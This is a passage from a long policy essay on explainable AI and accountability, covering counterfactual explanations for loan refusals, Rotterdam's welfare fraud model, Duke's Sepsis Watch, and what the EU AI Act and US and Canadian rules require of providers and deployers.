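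The third kind of evidence concerns facts outside the model. A student flagged by software for cheating could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay, and a loan applicant could produce a signed contract for a better job. The argument for listening to them is that decisions should take all the available evidence into account, and Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible model makes no more mistakes on average when it has more information. For the number of mistakes, this holds only if the bank lends whenever repayment is more likely than not. For a stricter bank, extra information can increase the number of wrong refusals, though not the total cost of its mistakes by its own standards. In practice, the bank rarely has a model that can weigh a job contract, so a person has to do it, knowing that applicants will submit only evidence in their favour.

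Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have rights to all this. The argument is good for two of the three kinds. The right of access covers the applicant's data, and the right to give her point of view would mean little if the bank could ignore the documents she sent. It is less clear that a bank must train 20 models and report how many gave each result, because the Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the bank applied one model.

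### Letting applicants ask the questions

A bank that has to give one counterfactual can choose one that reveals no mistake, as Bordt and colleagues warned about explanations in general. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a ratio below a certain figure, she can see that something is wrong, because her real ratio is already lower. She learns nothing about the mistake if the bank tells her instead that a larger deposit would have helped. Showing her the record would be a simpler way to reveal the mistake.

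Advice for next time and evidence of discrimination also require different counterfactuals. Recourse has to concern things that a person can change, such as savings. Discrimination mostly concerns things that a person cannot change, such as race or age. Checking for discrimination is more work than it sounds, because a model might reject a Black woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or a Black man. With n such characteristics, each with one alternative to test, there are

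2ⁿ − 1

combinations to check, which is three for two characteristics and 31 for five.

In August 2026 Huang and Grote proposed letting applicants test several counterfactuals of their own. They discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down after a personality test. He could ask whether a better test result would have got him an interview. If so, he would still need to show that his condition explained the result and did not affect his work. Reports from his earlier jobs could help show that it did not affect his work, but an employer's automatic explanation would not take them into account.

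In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual about his diet shows him that he should bring up his diagnosis, though it does not prove the prediction wrong. Helping people find the neglected facts and wrong entries that can reverse a decision may be the best use of counterfactuals in a challenge.

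Many people would not know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could help them, as a doctor's questions help a patient who cannot say what might have caused a headache. They acknowledge that case workers need salaries and that the number of queries has to be limited, because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer other people's private data. Their proposal is less ambitious than that of Freiesleben and colleagues. An applicant needs to show only a serious possibility of error, enough to make the bank review her case. Anna could meet that standard and still be rightly refused after the review.

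### Reasons in place of explanations

Górski wants the bank to justify its decision to the applicant. He argues that technical explanations serve developers, and that giving them to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction" of compliance. In his research, lawyers who saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP were unsure how to interpret it.

Górski compares the bank to a court. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, and cannot simply say that an expert witness decided the matter. The judge does not have to describe the brain activity behind the ruling. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency's score should meet the same standard. Its letter would state the facts of the application, the legal and contractual rules, and why those facts led to refusal. European guidelines already recommend a similar approach, in which organisations say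 which categories of data they used, why those data are relevant, and how the resulting profile affected the decision.

A letter of reasons would help the applicant challenge the refusal much more than a list of Shapley values would. If the bank says that it refused her because her job is insecure, she can send her employment contract. The letter would also make the bank defend its rules, which no counterfactual explanation does.

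The bank could write good reasons for a decision that the model made on other grounds. A judge's stated reasons may also differ from the real ones, but another court can examine whether they support the result. An applicant refused a €10 contract usually has no such court to turn to. Górski suggests that language models could draft the letters, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. That would make the problem worse unless the bank also checked each letter against the model, because lay people in the skin cancer experiment followed wrong advice more often when it came with a written explanation. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a letter of reasons also cannot replace an account of the procedure that the company actually applied. Górski's position is consistent with this if the bank has to provide both, and he does say that the right to an explanation should include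 a technical explanation as well as a justification.

### A trial with planted mistakes

These proposals could be compared directly. Researchers could take old loan files and plant known mistakes in some of them, such as a duplicated debt, a court judgment against someone else, or a missing job contract that should have changed the decision. Other files would contain sound refusals. Volunteers would learn an applicant's true circumstances and then try to get the refusal reversed, and bank staff who did not know which files contained mistakes would rule on each challenge. The researchers would randomly give each volunteer one of the following:

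- a letter of reasons
- one counterfactual chosen by the bank
- a copy of the data the bank used
- the data and ten queries to the model
- the data, ten queries and a case worker

The main result would be the share of wrong refusals that each group got reversed. The researchers would also have to count reversals of sound refusals, because otherwise the best method might just be the one that made people most persistent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in justified reversals from 20 to 30 per cent, they would need about

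7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

wrongly refused files in each group. If a copy of the data worked as well as the queries and the case worker, regulators could require something that costs the bank very little.

The volunteers would all challenge their refusals because the researchers had asked them to, but real applicants may give up, especially over a small loan or a phone contract. A bank should follow the experiment with a trial on real refusals, randomly varying what it sends applicants. Independent reviewers would then check a sample of the refusals, including unchallenged ones, and count the mistakes that remained.

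## Do organisations turn explanations into accountability?

A refused applicant who proves that the bank counted one of her debts twice may get her loan, but if faulty software caused the mistake, other applicants will be affected until someone at the bank fixes the software. Accountability here means that particular people have to answer for decisions to someone who can make them change what they do. Whether explanations lead to accountability depends on what organisations do over months and years, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who observed one organisation or read its documents.

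### A fraud model in Rotterdam

People in the Netherlands who can work but cannot find a job, and who no longer qualify for unemployment insurance, can receive a benefit called bijstand. Municipalities must periodically re-examine recipients. If Rotterdam had picked people at random, each could have expected a re-examination about once every six years. But the city also used a machine learning model to score recipients for risk, and in 2019 the model prompted 22 per cent of fraud investigations. The city stopped using it in 2021. In 2023, journalists who had obtained the code and training data reported that the model performed poorly and singled out vulnerable groups.

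In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) analysed the case with methods from system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to the way people, machines and rules interact. They mapped who controlled what, from the consultants who interviewed recipients to the mayor and aldermen. At each point they asked what could go wrong if someone failed to act, acted at the wrong time or did something unsafe. They found five hazards and asked whether explanation methods could have reduced each one, assuming the methods worked as well as anyone could hope.

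| Hazard | What happened or could have happened | Could explaining the model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | The model used 315 inputs, some of them unsuitable for profiling, and learned from cases that staff had selected | Very little, because people have to judge which inputs are legitimate |
| Misread scores | Scores came without reasons, so staff could hardly object to them | Yes, in part |
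| Secrecy | The city did not tell recipients that a model had selected them | No |
| Weak complaints process | People who depend on a benefit may be reluctant to complain | Yes, in part |
| No learning from cleared cases | The city investigated some people several times | No |

The last hazard is the clearest example of what an explanation can miss. Suppose the model flags a woman partly because she missed appointments, and investigators find no fraud. If her file hardly changes, the model will flag her again. A perfectly faithful explanation will give the same reasons as before and miss the fault, which is that nobody made the first investigation count in her favour.

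Even two out of five may be generous. When the researchers looked at counterfactuals for this model, they found that one algorithm changed up to 70 inputs at once, which no recipient could act on. For complaints, they suggest recourse, such as telling people that keeping appointments lowers their score. That might help someone look less suspicious, but it would not help her show that the suspicion was wrong. A simpler kind of model would not have solved much either. With 315 inputs there are

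315 × 314 / 2 = 49,455

pairs of inputs to check for bias, and it takes about five inputs to describe a group such as single mothers.

The city had some ways to find the problem. Its data scientists ranked the inputs by importance and developed tests for unequal effects on different groups, but the people operating the model never actively used those tests. In 2021 the city's audit office reported that nobody was clearly responsible for the whole system.

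The city did not accept Buszydlik and colleagues' request for an interview, so they worked from public documents and cannot say why the tests went unused. Several of their hazards are things that could have happened, and other analysts might have divided them differently. "Two out of five" therefore does not mean explanations would have prevented 40 per cent of the harm.

### How cancer staff answer to one another

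*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) describes British cancer services where giving reasons to colleagues was part of the job. The paper brings together three ethnographies, chosen from about 20 years of healthcare research, in which researchers watched people work and recorded in detail what they said and did.

The first study followed radiologists in the UK breast screening programme, where two radiologists read every mammogram. The first reader recorded on a shared form whether to recall the woman and added a brief comment, such as "new". The second could reply, and in one case suggested that the feature was related to hormone replacement therapy. Such notes would mean little to an outsider, but they were enough for a colleague who did the same work. The form also stayed on file in case anyone later questioned the decision.

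The second study observed meetings where staff planned cancer treatment. A clinician summarised each patient's history, a radiologist showed the images, and a pathologist reported on the tissue. Nurses and administrative staff could add facts or correct errors. The clinician wrote down the decision in front of everyone who had contributed to it, so anyone who disagreed could say so before treatment began.

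In the third study, radiologists tried out a program intended to replace the first reader. It marked suspicious areas on the mammogram without giving reasons, so the radiologists had to supply their own. One dismissed a row of marks because they were "all on innocent things". Another recognised that the program had marked a flaw in the image near the edge of the film, a mistake they had seen it make before. Procter and colleagues call this accumulated knowledge a "biography" of the system. They warn that it was probably incomplete and partly wrong, because the radiologists relied on memory and had no real knowledge of how the program worked.

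Hospitals never adopted the program, and Procter and colleagues blame this partly on its lack of explanations. But the program also marked a great many harmless features, and the study cannot separate the two causes. Procter and colleagues argue that even an accurate system would have to give reasons, because doctors need them to account for their own decisions. This convincingly describes how these staff worked, but it does not show that answering to colleagues prevents mistakes, because the ethnographies did not count mistakes.

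The researchers acknowledge that critics may call the studies out of date. They argue that staff still have to justify what they do when technology changes. That may be true, but software can also change who is there to ask them. In the Swedish screening trial, the AI sent some mammograms to only one radiologist, so no second reader could question her comment.

Herrmann's industrial case studies, published in January 2026, add an example of explanations that lead to changes in the software. The pump manufacturer's data analysts also meet the software's developers every week, so when the analysts and technicians work out why the AI raised a false alarm, the analysts can tell the developers, who can change the software. Rotterdam seems to have lacked a way to get explanations to people who could act on them.

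At the other company, a car manufacturer's chassis plant, Herrmann drew on company documents and four interviews to identify 77 challenges in introducing the software. False warnings were among the worst, because each one sent an operator to inspect a machine. Operators coped by collecting warnings and deciding which were urgent. Both cases concern machines, though, and the pump manufacturer's customers can switch suppliers if nobody answers their questions, an option that a benefit recipient doesn't have.

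### Sepsis Watch, a model nobody explained

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina put almost no effort into explaining its sepsis model and a great deal into organising the work around it. The model, Sepsis Watch, uses deep learning to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), written by the team that built and evaluated the system, argues that doctors already use laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, much as London argued about drugs. Experts also disagree about what counts as sepsis, so it is unclear what a good explanation of the model's output would refer to.

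The system works as follows:

1. Every hour, the model calculates a new risk score for each adult patient in the emergency department.
2. A specialist nurse checks the scores on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about every patient who scores above 60 per cent or already meets the criteria for sepsis.
3. The doctor decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis.
4. If so, the nurse tracks the treatment until it is complete, because doctors at Duke thought that most failures came from poor follow-up and not from missed diagnoses.

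At the 60 per cent threshold, only about one high-risk flag in five was correct, so doctors had to reject most of them. Duke had reason to worry that they would lose patience. An earlier alert had popped up more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications. Duke put a nurse between the software and the doctor to prevent a repeat.

Nurses and doctors helped design the system, and a few clinicians used it for three months before the launch. The team then trained nurses one to one. Each month a committee of hospital leaders reviewed problems and decided on changes, and an outside board monitored safety. The clinical team set targets and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. Staff received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to a drug label, which listed the model's test results. The sheet warned against using the model in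 intensive care without further evaluation and stated that the model gave no reasons for its scores.

An anthropologist with separate funding interviewed 27 people and observed the work for more than 30 hours. Staff may have trusted the model too much at first, but they adjusted over time. Without being told to, the nurses also started opening a patient's records before phoning the doctor, so they could answer questions. They could not explain the score, but they could explain why the patient might or might not have sepsis, and that was what the doctor needed to decide.

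This is good evidence that a hospital can introduce a deep model without explaining it, but weaker evidence of accountability. Sendak and colleagues were describing their own product and do not report how often staff caught its errors. The nurse's check also mainly catches false alarms, because nobody phones about a patient the system fails to flag.

### What happened after the launch

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, reports that the hospital doubled its compliance with a three-hour treatment standard after the system launched in November 2018, but gives no comparison with similar hospitals. *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the official registry entry, lists the hospital's study as complete, with 32,003 patients in a single group. That design makes it hard to separate the effect of the software from the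 effects of the nurses, the training and managers' attention to sepsis.

*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments run by another organisation, Summa Health. The model gave a randomly chosen case of sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it between 90.6% and 96.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is an impressive result for the network. But if Sendak and colleagues are right that the nurses, training and committee made the system work, the most important test is whether another hospital can reproduce those.

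*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, published in January 2024, came closer to measuring the benefit to patients by comparing results at two emergency departments before and after they introduced a different deep learning model. The in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and compliance with treatment standards rose by 5.0 points. Nurses reported alerting the doctor in about 55 per cent of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. This supports Duke's emphasis on the nurse's phone call, though nurses may have been quicker to alert doctors about patients who looked more seriously ill.

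Before-and-after comparisons can mislead. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, a 2026 study of four English hospital organisations, found that deaths among patients with serious infections fell at all four after they introduced digital alerts. After the researchers adjusted for patient mix, admission patterns and existing trends, only one still showed a statistically significant fall linked to the alerts. Duke's increase in compliance might also shrink after similar adjustments, even though compliance doubled.

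### Oversight as an excuse

Rotterdam's officials were supposed to filter the model's suggestions, and Duke's doctors make the final diagnosis. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring such oversight can do more harm than having no rule, because people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. He says the requirement still makes the algorithm look safe, so a government agency can adopt a flawed one with less scrutiny. When it causes harm, the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

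The experiments on over-reliance support the first step of Green's argument. Rotterdam fits the second step fairly well, since the city had human review and still acted on many of the model's biased suggestions. Nobody knows whether officials would have rejected the model without the promise of human review, and this part of the argument needs the most evidence. The clearest example of the third step is SecureCorp's firing of Julie, a case from outside government.

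Duke is a harder case for Green. Its developers had a rule that "you build it, you own it", and its leaders met every month to discuss failures, so responsibility did not rest only with the doctor on duty. However, the Model Facts sheet states that the model is "not meant to guide or drive clinical care". Each high score leads a nurse to phone a doctor, so the model does influence care. After a death, a hospital could use a disclaimer like that to argue that the doctor alone was responsible.

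Green's argument shows that naming a human reviewer is no substitute for fixing a bad system, and that someone with the power to withdraw the system should answer for keeping it in use. It does not show that hospitals and agencies should remove the reviewer.

### A duty to explain without the evidence

An organisation may be willing to answer for a decision but unable to reconstruct it. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis by Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot published on 25 November 2026, argues that EU law increasingly makes clear which organisation must explain a decision, but that the organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. For example, a lender may run its own rules on top of a supplier's software, which sends data to a model that a third company hosts and updates, so each company knows only part of what happened.

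Ordinary records often do not fill the gap. Jankov and Piernot write that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but leave out the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved and the thresholds applied to its output. Suppose that each of those four things changed once during the spring, and that the bank refused an applicant at some point in the same season. If nobody recorded when the changes took place, there are

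2⁴ = 16

combinations of old and new that could have produced her refusal. Running her application again in the autumn would test a seventeenth possibility if the supplier had updated the model once more.

Such a bank cannot tell her which procedure it "actually applied", as the Court of Justice requires in fully automated cases. A post-hoc explanation would not help, because it might describe a model that never assessed her. Jankov and Piernot argue this as practitioners and do not measure how common the problem is. SecureCorp, which could not inspect its vendor's model, had a similar problem.

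Rotterdam, by contrast, held the code, the model file and the training data, and was the only one of dozens of cities the journalists contacted that agreed to share its code. It could have investigated almost any of the model's scores, but it had not made anyone clearly responsible for doing so. An organisation can therefore leave people without an answer if it lacks either access to the evidence or someone responsible for using it.

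### Comparing hospitals that use the same software

Case studies show how accountability can break down, but not how much each part of an organisation contributes to it. To measure that, researchers would need to compare many organisations that use the same system in different ways. The Epic Sepsis Model would suit such a study because hundreds of US hospitals use it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, tested the current version in four health systems and found that its accuracy varied considerably between them. Researchers comparing hospitals would therefore have to measure the model's accuracy at each one first. Otherwise, they might credit a committee with better results that came from the model fitting that hospital's patients better.

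They could then randomly assign hospitals to show doctors an explanation with each alert or the alert alone. Separately, they could assign half the hospitals to appoint a person who must review errors every month and has the power to change or suspend the system. Independent reviewers would examine a sample of patients, including some who triggered no alert, and count how many of the system's errors staff corrected before they affected treatment. If the socio-technical view is right, the results might look like these invented figures:

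| | Alert only | Alert with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangements | 20% corrected | 22% corrected |
| Person with power to change the system | 30% corrected | 45% corrected |

Explanations add 2 points under the usual arrangements and 15 points where someone has to act on them. If the model-centred view is right, explanations should help about equally in both cases.

The trial would have to be large, because errors at one hospital tend to have the same causes. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases by

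1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases from each hospital and ρ measures how alike they are. As in the trial with planted mistakes in loan files, detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent takes about 290 errors per group if they are unrelated. With 50 errors from each hospital and a ρ of 0.05, it takes about 1,000, or 20 hospitals per group. That makes 40 hospitals to test the effect of the responsible person, and about 160 to find out whether explanations help ten points more where there is one. By this standard, Duke is a single observation.

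If hospitals objected to being left out, all of them could adopt the new arrangements at different times, in random order. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial of sepsis screening on hospital wards that used this design with about 60,000 patients, so the method is practical on a large scale.

The reviewers should also return after six months to see whether the same errors are still occurring, and record what each hospital did after the serious ones, such as changing the software, giving staff more time or disciplining a doctor. If hospitals with a responsible person disciplined doctors just as often as the others did, and changed the software no more often, the new role would have become the kind of cover that Green describes.

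## What current law and regulators require

The EU's AI Act will require hospitals and banks to put trained people with authority in charge of high-risk AI systems, but it won't require anyone to test whether those people catch errors. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer.

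None of these duties specifies an explanation method, so a legal expert had to work out what each provision implied for the study that ranked methods against the Act. The wording supports different views in different places.

| Duty | Telling words or contents | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | "General logic" of the system and its algorithms | Model-centred |
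| The same | Accuracy for particular groups; signed test reports | Performance-first |
| Logs (Article 12) | "Traceability" over the system's lifetime | Socio-technical |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Accuracy in every case; help with explaining outputs "where applicable" | Mostly performance-first |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | "Interpretation tools"; awareness of over-reliance; power to override | Model-centred and socio-technical |
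| Deployers' duties (Articles 26 and 27) | "Competence, training and authority"; complaint arrangements | Socio-technical |

### The provider's documentation and logs

Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, the provider must write a technical file showing how the system meets the Act's requirements. The file is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that check some products before sale. Article 11 does not mention organisations that use the system, such as hospitals or banks, as readers.

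The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider to describe the system's general logic, what it optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Engineers usually call a network's weights its parameters, and nobody could state the relevance of millions of weights one by one. For a deep network, the requirement makes sense only if "parameters" means something like inputs and settings.

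The provider also has to record its main design choices and the reasons for them. A company that chose a deep network over a scoring table must therefore say why, but it does not have to have tried the table. Even Rudin's weaker rule would require the company to try it.

The requirements on testing are more concrete. The file must include the metrics, the test data, the system's accuracy for specific groups, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system. Smaller companies may supply this information in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

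The European Commission's *Article 12* requires systems to automatically log events that help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance. These include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The provider of a system that assesses loans or flags X-rays could therefore argue that it need not log the model version or the explanation shown to the user, although a bank without such records cannot reconstruct a loan refusal.

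Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for cancer screening. In the Swedish trial, some cancers were found up to two years after a screening round, by which time a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have no logs left to examine.

### Instructions and oversight

The Act's main explainability requirement, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, is that a high-risk system be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It does not require that the patient or loan applicant be able to interpret the output.

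For every system, the provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, such as poor lighting for eye photographs. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

For deep learning, a provider could read those two words as "if the system has such a function", in which case a network without one needs no entry. A regulator could reply that the general duty of transparency has no such exception. The provider might still meet that duty without explaining the network, for example by telling doctors how often flags at each score level turn out to be right. These figures help a doctor interpret a score, but she could not learn from them that the network had reacted to a scanner mark.

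The article also requires instructions to be "correct", which gives regulators a way to act against unfaithful explanations even though the Act does not use the word "faithful". If the instructions state that a heat map shows which parts of the lung led to the flag, and a test with planted marks shows otherwise, the instructions are incorrect.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of writing this psychological concept into a statute.

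Awareness of automation bias is an odd requirement, because a radiologist can know all about the bias and still accept a wrong flag at the end of a long shift. A provider could probably claim to meet it with an on-screen warning, and in one experiment a general disclaimer did not help medical students. Counting how many wrong flags radiologists reject would be a better check, though Article 14 doesn't require it. Annex IV requires the provider to assess which technical measures people need to interpret the output, but that assessment doesn't test whether the measures work.

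### What the hospital and the bank must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is very close to the socio-technical view's demand for someone with time, knowledge and authority, except that it doesn't mention time. "Support" may include time, but a bank that allows three minutes per application could dispute that.

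Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Rotterdam's fraud model ran for years without such a rule. The duty also partly addresses Green's worry that organisations will blame the human reviewer, because it makes the organisation responsible for deciding to stop using the system. Banks, though, meet this monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law.

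Article 27 also requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before first use. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* requires the assessment to describe, among other things, the people likely to be affected, the specific harms they might suffer, how human oversight will work, and the arrangements for governance and complaints. Rotterdam would have had to write down who was responsible for its model, but it could have described a weak complaints process without improving it.

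The flagged X-ray falls outside several of these rules. Articles 27 and 86, and the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system on them, cover only the systems listed in Annex III, which normally leaves out imaging software. The Act therefore requires a bank to tell a loan applicant that it uses a high-risk system, but does not require the hospital to tell the patient.

The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 also weakened a more general duty, which had required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support staff knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The people who oversee high-risk systems still need "the necessary competence", so a hospital cannot rely on the looser rule for radiologists who oversee them.

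### When another company supplies the model

Many providers build on someone else's model. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts free and open-source tools but covers general-purpose models, such as the large language model in the benefits office.

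If a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to share its documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Such an agreement with its vendor would have helped SecureCorp. It might not give full access to the model, however, because the access has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Few suppliers of language models offer access to internal activity, so a benefits office will probably get test results and a list of known failures.

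The regulation also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order companies it supervises to provide access to their systems and explanations of them. "Explanation" here means a company answering an investigator's questions, and the investigator can check the answers against the system.

### The new timetable

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and welfare software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products, such as imaging software in medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before.

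The European Union says it delayed the rules because standards, guidance and national enforcement authorities were not ready on time, and applying the rules without them would have made companies' costs much higher. This is a fair reason to delay requirements whose meaning is unclear, such as being "sufficiently transparent", but a weaker one for duties that need no technical standard, such as giving an overseer authority to override the system.

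The exemption for older systems whose design does not change significantly is broad, because selling one unit before the new duties begin exempts every other unit of the same model. If a company sells a single X-ray system in July 2028, a private hospital could buy another of the same model in 2031, and neither the company nor the hospital would have the new duties as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems that public authorities will use, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

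The exemption could discourage improvements. A company that retrains its network, or replaces an unfaithful heat map with something better, may worry that it has changed the design enough to lose the exemption. The Commission could help by saying in its guidelines that a better explanation display does not count as a significant change.

Imaging companies also cannot yet be sure how much of Article 13 will apply to their X-ray software. The Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, where the law on a product already protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties begin.

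### Standards still in draft

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards written by CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following a listed standard meets the duties that standard covers.

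CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the EU AI Act. It covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to control its own work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect. The standard does not specify how good an explanation has to be.

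The standards closer to explainability are less advanced:

- **Logging.** A European draft went out for comment in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June, as Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports.
- **Transparency.** The draft, prEN 18229-2, will contain requirements as well as definitions, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.
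- **Human oversight.** The German standards body took comments on the draft until 7 October 2026, as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows.

The transparency standard covers every sector, so it is unlikely to set a pass mark for pneumonia flags or loan refusals.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that some AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that the committee would then deal with comments in the next version. A patient group that objected to the definition of transparency might therefore get it changed only after companies had started to follow the old one. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa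 Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more openness about how the standards bodies work.

In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. It describes aims and approaches for explaining AI systems to different audiences. It is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, so a system that follows it is not presumed to comply with the Act.

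### Medicine: when a doctor can check the reasons

Regulators in medicine, finance and aviation have each had to decide who needs to understand a system and what can stand in for understanding.

| Rules | Who must understand what | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | For some software, the doctor must be able to review the basis of a recommendation | For devices, the regulator's review of safety and effectiveness |
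| US credit law | The applicant must learn the main reasons for a refusal | Reasons that match the factors the lender used |
| Canada's model risk guideline | The bank's or insurer's own staff must understand the model's risks and limits | Documentation, review and monitoring, in proportion to the risk |
| European aviation guidance | Pilots and controllers need usable information during operation; engineers and investigators need more detail | Controlled data and training, testing, and checks on how people use the system |

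The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. The pneumonia network analyses medical images, so it is a device however well its recommendations are explained, and its maker must satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective.

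For other software, a good explanation can replace FDA review. The rule works well for a program that applies a published dosing guideline to a patient's weight and kidney function, because the doctor can look up the guideline and repeat the calculation. It is riskier for a deep network with a written explanation, because people can read a plausible argument, as the lay people in the skin cancer experiment did, without reviewing the basis of the recommendation.

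In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's purpose, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. Like "where applicable" in Article 13, this qualifier allows for devices whose logic the maker cannot usefully describe.

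### Credit: the closest thing to a prescribed method

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it is not enough to say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary also contains a faithfulness requirement, much older than deep learning, that the reasons accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

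The commentary even suggests how to find the reasons in a points-based scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The largest shortfalls are the main reasons. Suppose the figures were these:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
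|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 35 |
| Payment history | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Debt | 15 | 25 | 22 |

Compared with people who only just passed, she falls short by 8 points on income, 10 on debt and 4 on the remaining factor, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 15 points on income, 7 on debt and 3 on the remaining factor, so income is the main reason. The commentary accepts either comparison, so ordinary scoring tables already posed the problem of choosing a reference customer, which also arises with Shapley values.

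The commentary also allows any method that gives substantially similar results. Anyone can check that similarity when the model is a points table. A deep network has no separate points for income and debt, so the lender has to estimate them, perhaps with Shapley values, and has no table to check the estimates against. This gives a bank that wants to be sure of complying another reason to prefer an interpretable model.

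The applicant still learns little, because the lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or why it matters. The applicant might spot a false entry from this, but could not challenge the lender's rule.

Canada's banking and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, aims instead to stop bad models from endangering the institutions that use them. Its Guideline E-23, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models. Institutions must keep track of their models, rate the risk of each, and match the depth of review to the rating. They must also monitor models in use and eventually retire them. The guideline does not prescribe an explanation method.

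This approach would catch a model that misjudged defaults across a loan portfolio. It is less likely to help one applicant whose debt the bank entered twice, because her case hardly affects the bank's losses. A lender operating in both countries would need good model records for the Canadian regulator and accurate individual reasons for its American applicants, and meeting one requirement would not meet the other.

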